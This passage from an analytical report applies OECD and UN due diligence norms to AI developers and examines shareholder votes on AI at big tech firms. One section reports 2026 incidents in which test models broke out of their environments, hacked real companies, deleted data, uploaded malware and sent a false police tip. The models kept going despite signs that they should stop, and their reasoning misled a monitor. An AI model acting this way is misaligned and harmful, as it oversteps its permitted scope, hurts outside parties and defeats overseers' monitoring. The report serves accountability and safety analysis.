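The older instruments could in turn adopt the AI pledges' idea of deciding in advance when to stop. Due diligence does not require a company to say beforehand what finding would make it abandon a project. A mining company could do this as easily as an AI developer, for example by stating the level of contamination in a village's water at which it would close the mine. The threshold would have to be more precise than those most AI developers have set so far.

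Companies also agreed at Seoul to share sensitive details they could not publish with trusted bodies, including their home governments. This modest pledge would help the National Contact Points. The British contact point never got such details from Gamma, the spyware seller. If an AI developer faced a complaint about skipped safety tests, it could show the results to the contact point in confidence, and it would be awkward to refuse after making the Seoul pledge.

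## The OECD's 2026 due diligence guidance for AI

Unlike the White House and Seoul pledges, the OECD Guidelines expect companies to provide remedy for harm. But governments wrote them for every industry, so they contain little about how to build a model safely. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published on 19 February 2026, covers both remedy and model safety. Parts of it concern decisions very few companies face, such as whether to train a smaller model because a larger one might be unsafe.

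According to the OECD's foreword, an expert group of more than 100 people from governments, companies, unions and civil society did the groundwork for the guidance. Two OECD committees, one for digital policy and one for investment, oversaw the project, and the guidance was launched at the New Delhi summit. The OECD's announcement lists all its member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU as backers. The United States, where most leading developers are based, is a member and has therefore endorsed the guidance.

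Companies do not have to follow the guidance. The OECD keeps it separate from questions of legal liability and warns companies not to treat it as a guide to complying with any law. National Contact Points can refer to it when they handle complaints.

### Three groups of companies

The guidance sorts companies by what they do:

- **Suppliers of inputs** provide data, data labelling, code, computing power, chips or money. Investors and cloud providers belong here.
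- **Developers and operators** design, train, test, release or run AI systems. This group includes companies that release open-source software, and it can include those that adapt someone else's model.
- **Users** rely on AI in their own operations, products or services. A bank or a car maker would be a typical member.

One company can belong to several groups. Microsoft belongs to all three because it rents out computing power, trains models and builds AI into its own products. Most of the practical advice is for developers and operators. Users may give AI a low priority if their other activities do more harm. The guidance leaves out the mining and manufacturing behind AI chips, which the OECD covers in separate documents.

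### The six steps for a frontier developer

A developer begins by building due diligence into its policies and management. The OECD's most concrete suggestion here is to set risk thresholds in advance, so that staff can distinguish low, medium and high risks by severity and likelihood. These thresholds should "guide appropriate responses or trigger deeper due diligence". The Seoul commitments are stricter, because signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Under the OECD guidance, the developer should also put its board in charge of responsible conduct on AI, give staff a way to report problems, and work out how to retire a system safely.

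In the second step, the developer looks for harm it might cause. The OECD reproduces a list of potentially high-risk uses from the EU AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima code. The list includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uses, specifically AI's potential to lower the barriers to designing or acquiring weapons. Misuse counts if the company could reasonably have foreseen it, so a developer could not disregard attempted bioterrorism on the grounds that the user was misusing the product.

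The developer should also consider harm that could occur before release. The guidance gives two examples, theft of the model and misuse by insiders. Neither example covers an AI system that acts against its developer's intentions during testing, although the guidance warns that two harmless systems can become dangerous if they interact without guardrails. The developer then ranks the risks by severity and likelihood combined.

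The third step, prevention, contains most of the material on frontier AI. If a developer is not confident that it can train a safe model at the planned scale, it could train a smaller or weaker one. It should apply the best available alignment techniques, which are methods for getting a model to pursue the goals people intend. The OECD's example is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's goals from their behaviour. The OECD cites a 2023 GovAI publication for this.

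The suggested security measures include red-teaming, a programme to detect insider threats, and "securing model weights". The guidance gives no further detail on how to protect the weights or which attackers the protection should withstand.

The guidance gives more detail on release. A developer can widen access gradually as evidence about the risks comes in, and can choose from a range of options between a closed system and one that anyone can download. Before release, it should have a response plan that names the events that would require a correction and who would decide on it. If significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring, the developer should stop both development and deployment until it can manage the risks. The OECD wants "a high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of harm. If the developer cannot fix the model well enough, it should consider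 alternatives, such as retiring the model or working out a response with governments and the rest of the industry.

Stopping development is a strong measure that few companies outside AI have ever had to plan for, but the trigger for it comes late. If a developer expects its next model to be dangerous but no harm is apparent yet, only the weaker suggestion to train a smaller model applies.

The last three steps deal with what happens afterwards:

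- **Tracking.** The developer documents its tests and metrics, and checks whether risks it once accepted are still acceptable. It can have its own staff or outsiders audit the results.
- **Communicating.** It publishes its reasons for putting some risks first, details of its red-teaming, and information on attempts to get around its safeguards.
- **Remedy.** If it caused or contributed to harm, it should help repair it, which can include shutting the system down so that the harm does not recur.

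A note to the guidance considerably weakens its advice on publication by letting companies withhold information that may endanger their competitive position, unless investors need it. The note has no similar exception for members of the public whom a model might harm. A developer could argue that almost any detailed test result would help its rivals.

### How firm the wording is

| Measure | The OECD's wording |
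|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | "Set" them |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uses | "Potentially" high-risk |
| Harm before release | "Consider" it |
| Training a smaller model | The company "could consider" it |
| Alignment techniques | "Apply" them |
| Protecting model weights | One example of a security measure |
| Staged release | "Consider" it |
| Stopping development | "Important" when harm is imminent or severe harm is occurring |
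| Retiring a system | "Develop processes" for it |

The difference between "apply" and "consider" matters less than it seems, because every measure in the table appears under the heading "practical examples for implementation", except the list of high-risk uses, which is also only illustrative. The OECD says the examples are not a complete checklist and that some will not suit every company. The main recommendation on prevention is much more general: a company should stop activities that cause or contribute to harm, and make and carry out plans to prevent future harm.

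A developer that never considered training a smaller model could therefore be following the guidance, provided it had some other credible plan. The examples are still useful to critics, because a developer that ignored all of them would struggle to explain what its plan was.

The OECD also describes due diligence as "a standard of improvement" and does not expect companies to resolve every risk at once. This approach is more reasonable for a retailer with thousands of suppliers than for a company about to release a single model to hundreds of millions of people.

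### Who causes, who contributes and who is linked

The OECD uses invented companies to illustrate the three degrees of involvement. In its example of causing harm, a company trains a generative model partly on its subscribers' private data without properly informing them. It then fails to stop the model from leaking the data in its answers. The company built and ran the system itself, so no one else shares the responsibility.

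The example of contributing to harm is software that monitors employees through cameras and emails and flags those who often criticise the company. The buyer, which has reportedly been fined for unlawful union busting, uses the results to dismiss workers it suspects of organising a union. The seller contributes to this harm because the software's intended use was likely to cause harm, the software lacked adequate safeguards, and the buyer's record made abuse more likely.

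The OECD then considers a variation in which the seller gives a university the same software for a study of productivity, but the university uses it to monitor its own staff without their consent. This time the seller has not contributed to the harm, because the stated use was unlikely to do harm and the university was not a foreseeably risky customer. The OECD does not say how the seller is involved in this case, but under its general definition the seller would presumably still be directly linked to the harm through its product.

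In the example of a direct link, a company developing a skin cancer detector buys labelled images from a supplier. The supplier's workers suffer psychologically from looking at graphic images all day and get no support. The developer is directly linked to this harm, but may come to contribute to it if the developer keeps buying the images and does nothing about the harm.

These scenarios involve at most two companies, but a frontier model usually reaches the public through more. Suppose a start-up builds a companion app for teenagers on a frontier developer's model, hosted by a cloud provider, and the app encourages several users to harm themselves. The guidance covers this kind of product fairly directly. It lists companionship for minors as a high-risk use, and its example of an irremediable impact is a chatbot that recommends self-harm.

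The start-up most likely caused the harm. It chose to serve teenagers, designed the character they talked to and ran the app without adequate protection. It should stop the harm and provide remedy.

**The model developer's** position depends on what it knew and what safeguards it built. If the start-up had disclosed its plans, and the developer's own tests had shown the model encouraging suicidal users, the developer would, much like the seller of the monitoring software, have contributed to the harm. It would owe a share of the remedy as well as a safer model. But if the start-up had claimed to be building a language tutor for adults, the case would be more like the university's, and the developer would probably be only directly linked to the harm. It should then use its leverage, for instance by restricting the start-up's access to the model. The OECD also suggests that developers set criteria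 for flagging risky sales and investigate those customers before approving them. A developer that skipped this check would find it harder to argue that it could not have known of the risk.

**The cloud provider** is further removed from the harm, since it sells computing power to the developer and may never have heard of the start-up. It is most plausibly directly linked to the harm. The guidance gives running servers as an example of an essential service that a company can restrict to gain leverage. But switching off the developer's servers would also cut off thousands of unrelated customers, so a sensible provider would first press the developer to act against the app. If the provider learned of repeated injuries and carried on as before, the skin cancer example suggests that it too might begin to contribute to the harm.

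The guidance does not allow companies to shift their responsibility onto others, so none of the three companies could excuse itself by blaming the other two. This improves on the amended EU directive, which mostly does not cover what customers do with a product.

If the developer had published the model's weights for anyone to download, it would still count as having deployed the model, but it could no longer cut off the start-up. The OECD acknowledges that licence terms may be difficult to enforce for fully downloadable systems. The developer has little control after it releases the weights, so it has to do most of its due diligence before deciding to release them.

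The start-up would have little leverage of its own. The guidance advises companies to concentrate their checks on "control points", the few firms on which many others depend, and names chipmakers and foundation models as candidates. But it acknowledges that customers may be unable to leave such suppliers. A customer unhappy with a developer's safety tests could complain but would often have to keep buying from that developer.

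### How it fits with other frameworks

For each of the six steps, the OECD lists related provisions in other frameworks so that companies can reuse work they have already done. The lists draw on the EU AI Act, the Hiroshima code, South Korea's AI Basic Act and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, among others. The OECD cautions that related provisions are not necessarily equivalent.

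The lists also show what the other frameworks cover least. The first step, on policies and management, has 18 entries, but remedy has only seven, and these don't include the AI Act, the Hiroshima code or the NIST framework. A developer that already follows these three would find much of the OECD's advice on managing risk familiar, and most of its new work would be on complaints and compensation. None of the lists includes the Seoul commitments, so a developer has to work out for itself how its frontier safety framework relates to the six steps.

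The guidance is also relevant to the dispute over whether rival developers may agree to slow down. Quoting the OECD Guidelines, it states that credible joint initiatives on responsible conduct typically do not breach competition law. It advises companies to consult competition authorities when in doubt and to be open about what they are doing, but warns that openness does not make an anticompetitive agreement legal. The guidance would not protect a developer in an American court, but the US government has endorsed it, and companies can cite it when they ask regulators for advice.

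### The dispute over the "risk-agnostic" approach

The OECD describes the guidance as "risk-agnostic", meaning it sets out a process for dealing with harm and leaves each company to identify its own most important risks. The OECD says it took this approach to keep the text "evergreen" as knowledge of AI's risks develops.

TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, objected the same day in *'Risk-agnostic' approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, calling the guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information". Its best argument is that if the OECD had recommended specific actions on specific risks, unions could have compared them with what a company was doing and pressed it to close the gap. They can do much less with guidance that leaves companies to set their own priorities.

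OECD Watch, which had lobbied over the text for two years, was also disappointed that the guidance does not set out the range of harm AI can do to people and the environment. It criticised the guidance for not mentioning repressive governments as users of AI. But it valued that the guidance applies the six steps to AI, and it recommended that campaigners cite the guidance in complaints and policy advice.

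The Manushya Foundation, a Southeast Asian human rights group, rejected the guidance altogether. Linis-Dinco (2026), in *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, argued that the language of risk turns human rights violations into probabilities that companies can manage or even accept. The statement also objects to the OECD's promise that responsible AI brings a competitive advantage, the guidance's exclusion of the mines and factories in the chip supply chain, and its use of the word "consider" where companies supply repressive states. Manushya wants global legislation to tax technology billionaires and fund binding, community-led ways of holding companies to account.

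Some of these criticisms go too far. The guidance covers risks to workers in its scenario about monitoring software and lists managing workers as a high-risk use, although TUAC complained that it makes no reference to the risks AI poses to workers. TUAC is right that collective bargaining is absent. Linis-Dinco called the lack of any mention of data labellers in countries like the Philippines "a moral failure". The OECD names no such country, but its skin cancer scenario is entirely about harm to labellers. On repressive states, the OECD only asks companies to "consider" staying out of places where they cannot respect human rights, but in the same passage it tells them more firmly to avoid helping to repress peaceful protest.

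The OECD has a point that examples of harm would age, since the guidance took more than two years to produce and AI changes much faster. But staff could update the examples every year in an annex, without reopening the six steps. The OECD also reprinted other bodies' list of high-risk uses, which will age just as quickly. Leaving most harms unnamed probably made it easier for so many governments to agree, though the OECD does not give this as a reason.

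The approach lets frontier developers decide for themselves whether to address loss of control. A developer can put it at the top of its list or leave it out, depending on whether it worries about the risk, and an outsider could cite no passage of the guidance to challenge the omission. The critics' proposals would not change this, because the harms they want named concern workers, human rights and the environment.

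### Uptake and the missing online tool

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it follows the guidance. The new version of the Hiroshima reporting form aligns with the guidance, so developers that complete it will answer some of the same questions, but this does not commit them to the six steps. OECD Watch's *50 years of the OECD Guidelines* (2026) reports that an Amazon representative joined a session on the future of the OECD Guidelines at their fiftieth anniversary. It also cites OECD research that found only 8% of large companies engage with stakeholders on human rights. Given that record, a voluntary recommendation is unlikely to make developers start consulting the people their models might harm.

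The OECD had planned to provide some of the missing detail online. When it released the guidance, its staff promised a navigation tool "later this year" with updates on new frameworks and uses. OECD Watch expected the tool to include models for applying the guidance to specific risks and types of company, which would answer much of the criticism. A notice from the Australian National Contact Point (AusNCP), *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), gave the launch date as the anniversary week beginning 29 June.

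There is no public sign that the launch took place. The OECD (2026) programme for the anniversary forum highlighted two other publications but not the tool. OECD's *Responsible business for a world in transition* (2026), a page updated after that week, does not mention it either. OECD Watch reported that delegates discussed how to implement the AI guidance, but it reported no launch. The tool may be only months late, or the OECD may have released it quietly. For now, developers looking for the OECD's advice on biological weapons will find one entry in a list of high-risk uses.

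## AI models that broke into outside systems in 2026 and the reach of rights-based norms

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had entered the computer systems of real companies during tests. The known damage was small, but some of the models worked for many hours against their developers' intentions and nobody stopped them, so the incidents resemble a loss of control on a very small scale. Because the incidents had real victims, we can use them to work through the steps of due diligence before asking whether the same norms could cover a catastrophe.

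### The break-ins

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, from January.

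All four incidents happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that Anthropic's Claude models had no internet access, but the test environment, supplied by an outside firm called Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake. The models also ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public products, because the tests measure what a model can do without them.

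- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. The July report mentioned access to several hundred rows of data. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
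- An internal research model broke into another company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar incident while testing Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

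CNN reported that Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also entered another company's systems during a test. Google's Gemini got into the websites of three companies in May. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that Google says the model stopped each time, but that Google disclosed the incident only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Anthropic has published far more detail than Meta or Google, which makes its cases the easiest to assess but does not mean its models behaved worse.

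### Who suffered harm, and who was responsible

The users whose data Opus 4.7 took have the clearest human rights claim, because privacy is a human right. The companies also suffered losses, but the UN Guiding Principles concern human rights and barely cover a firm's deleted records or the cost of cleaning up its servers. The OECD Guidelines, which include a chapter on technology, cover such losses better.

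Anthropic built the models, ordered the tests and ran them without the usual safeguards, while Irregular supplied the environment. Anthropic could be said to have caused the harm, or both companies to have contributed to it. Either way, Anthropic should end the harmful activity and help provide a remedy. It could avoid the duty to help provide a remedy only if it were merely "directly linked" to the harm, which is implausible when its own model carried out the attack in its own test. Anthropic did not argue this, and wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

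The British test is harder to classify. The AI Security Institute ran it and deliberately switched on internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic probably contributed, because it had made a model that behaved recklessly without its safeguards, but the main responsibility lies with the institute. The Guiding Principles also cover the institute, as a state body, because their first part sets out the state's duty to protect people.

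In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, arguing that the models believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran the Mythos 5 test from several points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

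### What Anthropic could have foreseen

Anthropic had some warning, as it had already reported milder recklessness in earlier models, one of which had searched for users' credentials. In July it acknowledged that checking the environment's connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely. These are ordinary precautions when testing how well a model attacks computers. The OECD guidance advises companies to screen their suppliers and set up systems for monitoring incidents, and both recommendations fit this case closely.

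Anthropic should have foreseen that a test environment might leak, but it had less reason to expect that a model would explain away so much evidence that the leak was real. Its checks before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe, and it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

### How long the victims waited to hear

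| Event | Date | Anthropic found it | Anthropic told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three break-ins | April 2026 or later | 24 July | 27 July, though it could not yet reach one of the three organisations |
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

The false tip came from an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no such description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not using forms in general.

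Claude's false tip did not reach an investigator. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found it marked as spam in the website's records after Anthropic contacted them. Police still called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families. A more convincing tip could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person.

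Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. Its report says it notified them on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete. Nine days was a long time, since the finding involved one web form and a police force that was easy to identify. Anthropic could have sent a short warning before finishing the review, as it apparently did in July, when it notified the first victims three days after finding the break-ins.

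In every case, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew anything, so poor monitoring was a bigger failure than slow disclosure. The cases also expose a gap in the complaint procedures that the Guiding Principles recommend, because people cannot complain about harm they have not discovered. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusion, and the Philadelphia police did not know about the tip. For this kind of harm, the developer has to notify those affected promptly before they can complain.

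Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which models had worked around restrictions on real websites. It said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". A State Department official said that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department learned of the applications from Anthropic on 8 October and processed none of them, according to an Axios report cited in Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026).

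The White House responded by declaring that all AI companies must report and remedy such incidents as a matter of national security, but its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. Still, it came less than three months after OpenAI's first voluntary disclosure, and OpenAI had itself asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. Researchers then said that OpenAI's own agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A company that reports voluntarily chooses what to look for, and outsiders have little way of knowing what it missed.

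### The remedy that was due

The companies were owed help in repairing their systems, and Anthropic said in July that it was working with the two it had reached. They could also reasonably claim the cost of the repairs, though the July report does not mention compensation. The users of the company that Opus 4.7 attacked were owed at least a notice that someone had copied their data. That company would probably have to send the notice, because it knows who they are. An apology and a full account would be enough for the police.

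Guarantees against repetition matter most here, and Anthropic's first guarantees were too narrow. It stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, but other automated tests kept access to the live internet, and the 19 visa applications followed in August. The company did not suspend live access for all its internal evaluations until October. By then it had also tightened its monitoring and set conditions for outside firms that test its models without safeguards.

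Changing the models themselves is harder. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that the test deliberately provokes bad behaviour, and that the newer models did harm only when they had correctly stated that the situation was fake. The improvement is probably real, but a guarantee against repetition would need a much lower rate.

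Anthropic also agreed to an investigation by METR, a non-profit evaluator, for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. This is better tracking than Facebook accepted over Myanmar, where BSR's assessment excluded past violations.

### Ranking a small chance of mass death

All this harm was small enough to repair or had little effect. A developer also has to decide how much attention to give far worse but far less likely disasters. Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles gives priority to harms that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to remedy, whereas the OECD guidance ranks risks by both severity and likelihood.

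This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the difference. A developer expects three risks from a new model over one year, and rates the severity and likelihood of each as low (1), medium (2) or high (3).

| Invented risk | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Severity × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice | Certain | 20 | 20 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Leak of a million private conversations | Certain | 0 | 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
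| Help with an engineered pandemic | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

Under Principle 24 the pandemic comes first. Each death from bad advice is just as irreversible, but the pandemic reaches vastly more people.

The OECD's approach can give either answer. If the developer multiplies the chance by the number of deaths, the pandemic again comes first, with 100 expected deaths against 20. If it multiplies the bands instead, the pandemic comes last, behind a data leak that kills nobody. The "high" band covers both 20 deaths and 10 million. The OECD suggests setting thresholds for low, medium and high risk, which could easily lead a developer to a table like this one.

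Using expected deaths avoids that mistake but requires a probability that nobody can supply. At a chance of 1 in 500,000, the pandemic and the medical advice would tie, and at 1 in a million the pandemic would rank second. The ranking therefore depends on whether the developer's guess is right to within a factor of five. Current methods for estimating such risks are far less precise than that, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to choose the lower probability.

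A company that ranked risks by severity alone would spend its time on implausible scenarios, because someone can always imagine a worse disaster. Companies therefore first have to ask whether a scenario is credible, so likelihood still matters, but only as a minimum standard. Judging credibility is more workable than estimating whether the chance is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. Principle 24 also only sets the order in which companies address risks, so a developer that put the pandemic first would still have to deal with the medical advice.

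### The case that the norms already cover catastrophe

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have an international obligation to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. The argument starts from the right to life, which requires states to take active steps to protect life. It also relies on the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off measures against serious and irreversible harm. Druzin and colleagues consider this a general principle of international law. If both points hold, a government cannot wait for scientists to agree on the probability of extinction before it regulates AI.

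That argument is about states. The Guiding Principles link it to companies because they expect every company to respect internationally recognised human rights, including the right to life. A model that helped cause a pandemic would violate that right on an enormous scale.

The rest of the framework also suits catastrophic risk fairly well, because severity already depends partly on whether the harm can be remedied, and companies should start due diligence before anyone is harmed.

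Precaution is the weakest part of the argument. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact legal meaning is still disputed, and the Guiding Principles do not adopt it as a rule for companies. The UN Global Compact does, but only for environmental problems. Applying it to an AI developer therefore relies on an analogy with environmental harm. The analogy is reasonable, since an engineered pandemic is at least as irreversible as the loss of a species.

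### Five objections

Human rights norms are about people, which makes them hard to apply to a future catastrophe whose victims nobody can name. The break-ins partly resolve this difficulty by showing that a victim need not be identifiable in advance. The security company became a victim even though Mythos 5 had no information that it existed when the model uploaded its malicious software, and Anthropic could not have named the company beforehand either. Consultation remains a problem, because BSR could interview people in Myanmar, but a developer cannot interview those who might die in a pandemic in 2029. The Principles let the developer consult independent experts instead, but experts can only estimate the danger and have no authority to accept it for everyone else.

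*Remedy would also be impossible.* A developer could not compensate millions of dead people, and might not survive as a company to compensate their families. This removes one of the three parts of the UN framework, but it strengthens the case for prevention, because Principle 24 gives priority to harms that cannot be remedied. Developers can still remedy smaller failures. If they had to report and repair every break-in, they would have more reason to fix faults that could later contribute to something worse.

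The problem is harder if the danger comes from a race among developers. Each developer can say that its rivals would have built the same model a few months later, so its own decision changed nothing. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause. But the Principles do not require a company's contribution to be decisive. Several buyers can contribute to a supplier's illegal overtime even if the overtime would continue without any one of them. The Hague Court of Appeal accepted that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, although no single oil company determines the climate. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, each has a much larger share in the race than Shell has in global warming.

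This reply shows that a developer shares the responsibility, but not that one developer stopping on its own would help. If a careful company left the race, the remaining ones might be less careful. Under the Principles, such a company has at most a responsibility to use its leverage, for example by pressing governments for a common limit and offering to accept one itself. A developer that cites the race as its reason for continuing, and then lobbies against limits on the race, would be hard to defend under any reading of the Principles.

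Some philosophers think the worst thing about extinction is the loss of everyone who would have lived afterwards. Human rights norms protect living people and do not easily account for people not yet born. Suppose one disaster would kill 99% of humanity and another would kill everyone. The second is about 1% worse if measured by violations of the right to life, but far worse to someone who counts future generations. A developer does not need to settle this question to know that preventing either disaster should be a top priority. The disagreement would matter more to a government choosing how much to spend on preventing each.

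Finally, *the norms contain no agreed stopping point.* The Principles call for prevention but don't give a probability at which a company should cancel a model. The OECD guidance recommends a halt only once significant harm is imminent or severe harm has begun. A court or a National Contact Point could borrow a figure from elsewhere, but the 45% emissions cut that a Dutch court ordered Shell to make was overturned on appeal. This objection has no good reply yet. Human rights norms can establish that a developer must take catastrophic risk seriously and put it first, but someone else has to set the threshold for stopping.

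### What due diligence and frontier safety frameworks each miss

Frontier safety frameworks contain thresholds, however vague, because they are based on what a model can do. Due diligence begins by identifying people who might be harmed, then traces the harm back to the company. A company that uses only one of these methods will miss risks that the other would probably reveal.

The break-ins happened during the kind of test that safety frameworks rely on. Developers use these tests to learn about danger, so they may give less thought to the danger of running them. Anthropic itself concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. Under due diligence, a test is one of the company's own activities, and the company should assess it like any other.

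Frameworks have also addressed some dangers before others. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), writing for Anthropic, explained that the company's framework had so far taken effect mainly for deliberate misuse by people, and that commitments on misaligned models would follow once models became more capable. Their report put the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". That estimate may well have been correct, but in 2026 Anthropic's models did harm that was far below catastrophic and involved no human wrongdoer.

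Suppliers and contractors are another weak spot. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic left the vetting to vendors, many of which could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. These figures measure exposure and do not show that anyone sought a weapon. A company used to due diligence would have asked early on who the vendors were and how they checked people, as clothing and mining companies routinely do with business partners. To its credit, Anthropic published the figures in a risk report that its own framework requires.

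Due diligence that relies on interviews can also miss harms and risks. An auditor who interviewed the public in early 2026 would not have learned of the break-ins, because the victims had not noticed them. Anthropic found them only by searching its own test records. Interviews cannot establish whether a model can design a virus, either.

Methods that apply human rights to models directly also tend to need a specific use. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) turns the Guiding Principles into a way of measuring models. Evaluators choose a use, measure how often and how severely the output is harmful, and then interpret the scores for each right. The paper's trial had five models write news about Donald Trump's false claim that Haitian immigrants were eating pets, and examined what the results meant for readers' access to information and freedom of thought. The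 method leaves remediability out of the measurements, because whether anyone can correct an error depends on who is using the model. That makes sense for a newspaper with editors. But the most important fact about the risk of a pandemic is that the harm can't be remedied, and evaluators can't find that by studying a use such as news writing or lending.

A developer could combine the two approaches without waiting for a new norm. Before each dangerous-capability test, it would identify who outside the company could be harmed if the test went wrong, vet the firm that built the environment, and assign someone to monitor the test as it ran. It would promise to warn anyone affected within a fixed number of days. It would still use its framework to decide whether the model was too dangerous to release.

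The monitoring would need care. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 break-in, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

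## Investors and rankings as enforcers at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

Shareholders own a company and normally elect its directors, so they can press it to follow norms that no court enforces. The UN Guiding Principles also apply to investors. Under them, a pension fund that owns part of a company whose products harm people is usually directly linked to the harm and should use its leverage to reduce it.

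Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta provide a lot of evidence on how well enforcement by investors works. Shareholders voted on more than 175 proposals at the three companies over five years, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

### From private letters to selling shares

Investors usually begin by writing to a company privately and asking for a meeting. This costs little and sometimes works, though the company can ignore the letter. Microsoft, for example, hired outside experts to assess its human rights impact after shareholders objected to some of its sales to government agencies, and published the results. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) cites this as good practice.

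Large American funds have become more cautious about engaging with companies. In February 2025, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance suggesting that big investors who press management might have to file a more demanding disclosure of their stake. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports that many funds changed their practices as a result.

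If private talks fail, shareholders can file a resolution, a proposal that all shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. Most American resolutions are advisory, so a board can legally ignore one that wins a majority, although doing so may be embarrassing. Shareholders can also vote against the directors they hold responsible, which is a more personal threat but only works if they have enough votes.

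Finally, investors can sell their shares. The company loses no money when they do, and the buyer may care less about human rights. Selling hurts the company only if enough investors join in to lower the share price, which makes it more expensive to raise money and reward staff with shares. WWF put pressure on SOCO, the small oil company exploring in Virunga, by approaching its shareholders, but investors would have to sell an enormous number of shares to have the same effect on Alphabet.

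### The 2026 votes on AI

According to Glass Lewis, average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The first year with ten or more such proposals was also 2026. Across the American market, Zepralka and colleagues counted 20 AI proposals, none of which had passed when they wrote. Median support was about 10%.

The proposal closest to the UN Guiding Principles called for the audit committee of Alphabet's board to formally oversee AI risks to human rights. Its sponsors argued that in October 2025 Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its board committees' duties, where they had been since 2020, according to *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* by PRI, a UN-backed network of investors. The proposal won 3.7% of the vote. At Amazon, a proposal for a workers' advisory council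 on AI won 0.001%.

Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution, and that they may worry about overloading audit committees. The sponsors could reply that Alphabet's removal of human rights from the committees' duties was a clear problem.

Support changed little for proposals that shareholders voted on in both 2025 and 2026. Support for a request that Amazon explain how AI data centres would affect its climate targets fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. Support for a proposal on the ethics of AI training data went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. Most of the fall in the average since 2025 therefore probably came from newer or less popular proposals, and it does not necessarily mean that investors are losing interest in AI. No such comparison is available for the much larger drop from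 2024 to 2025.

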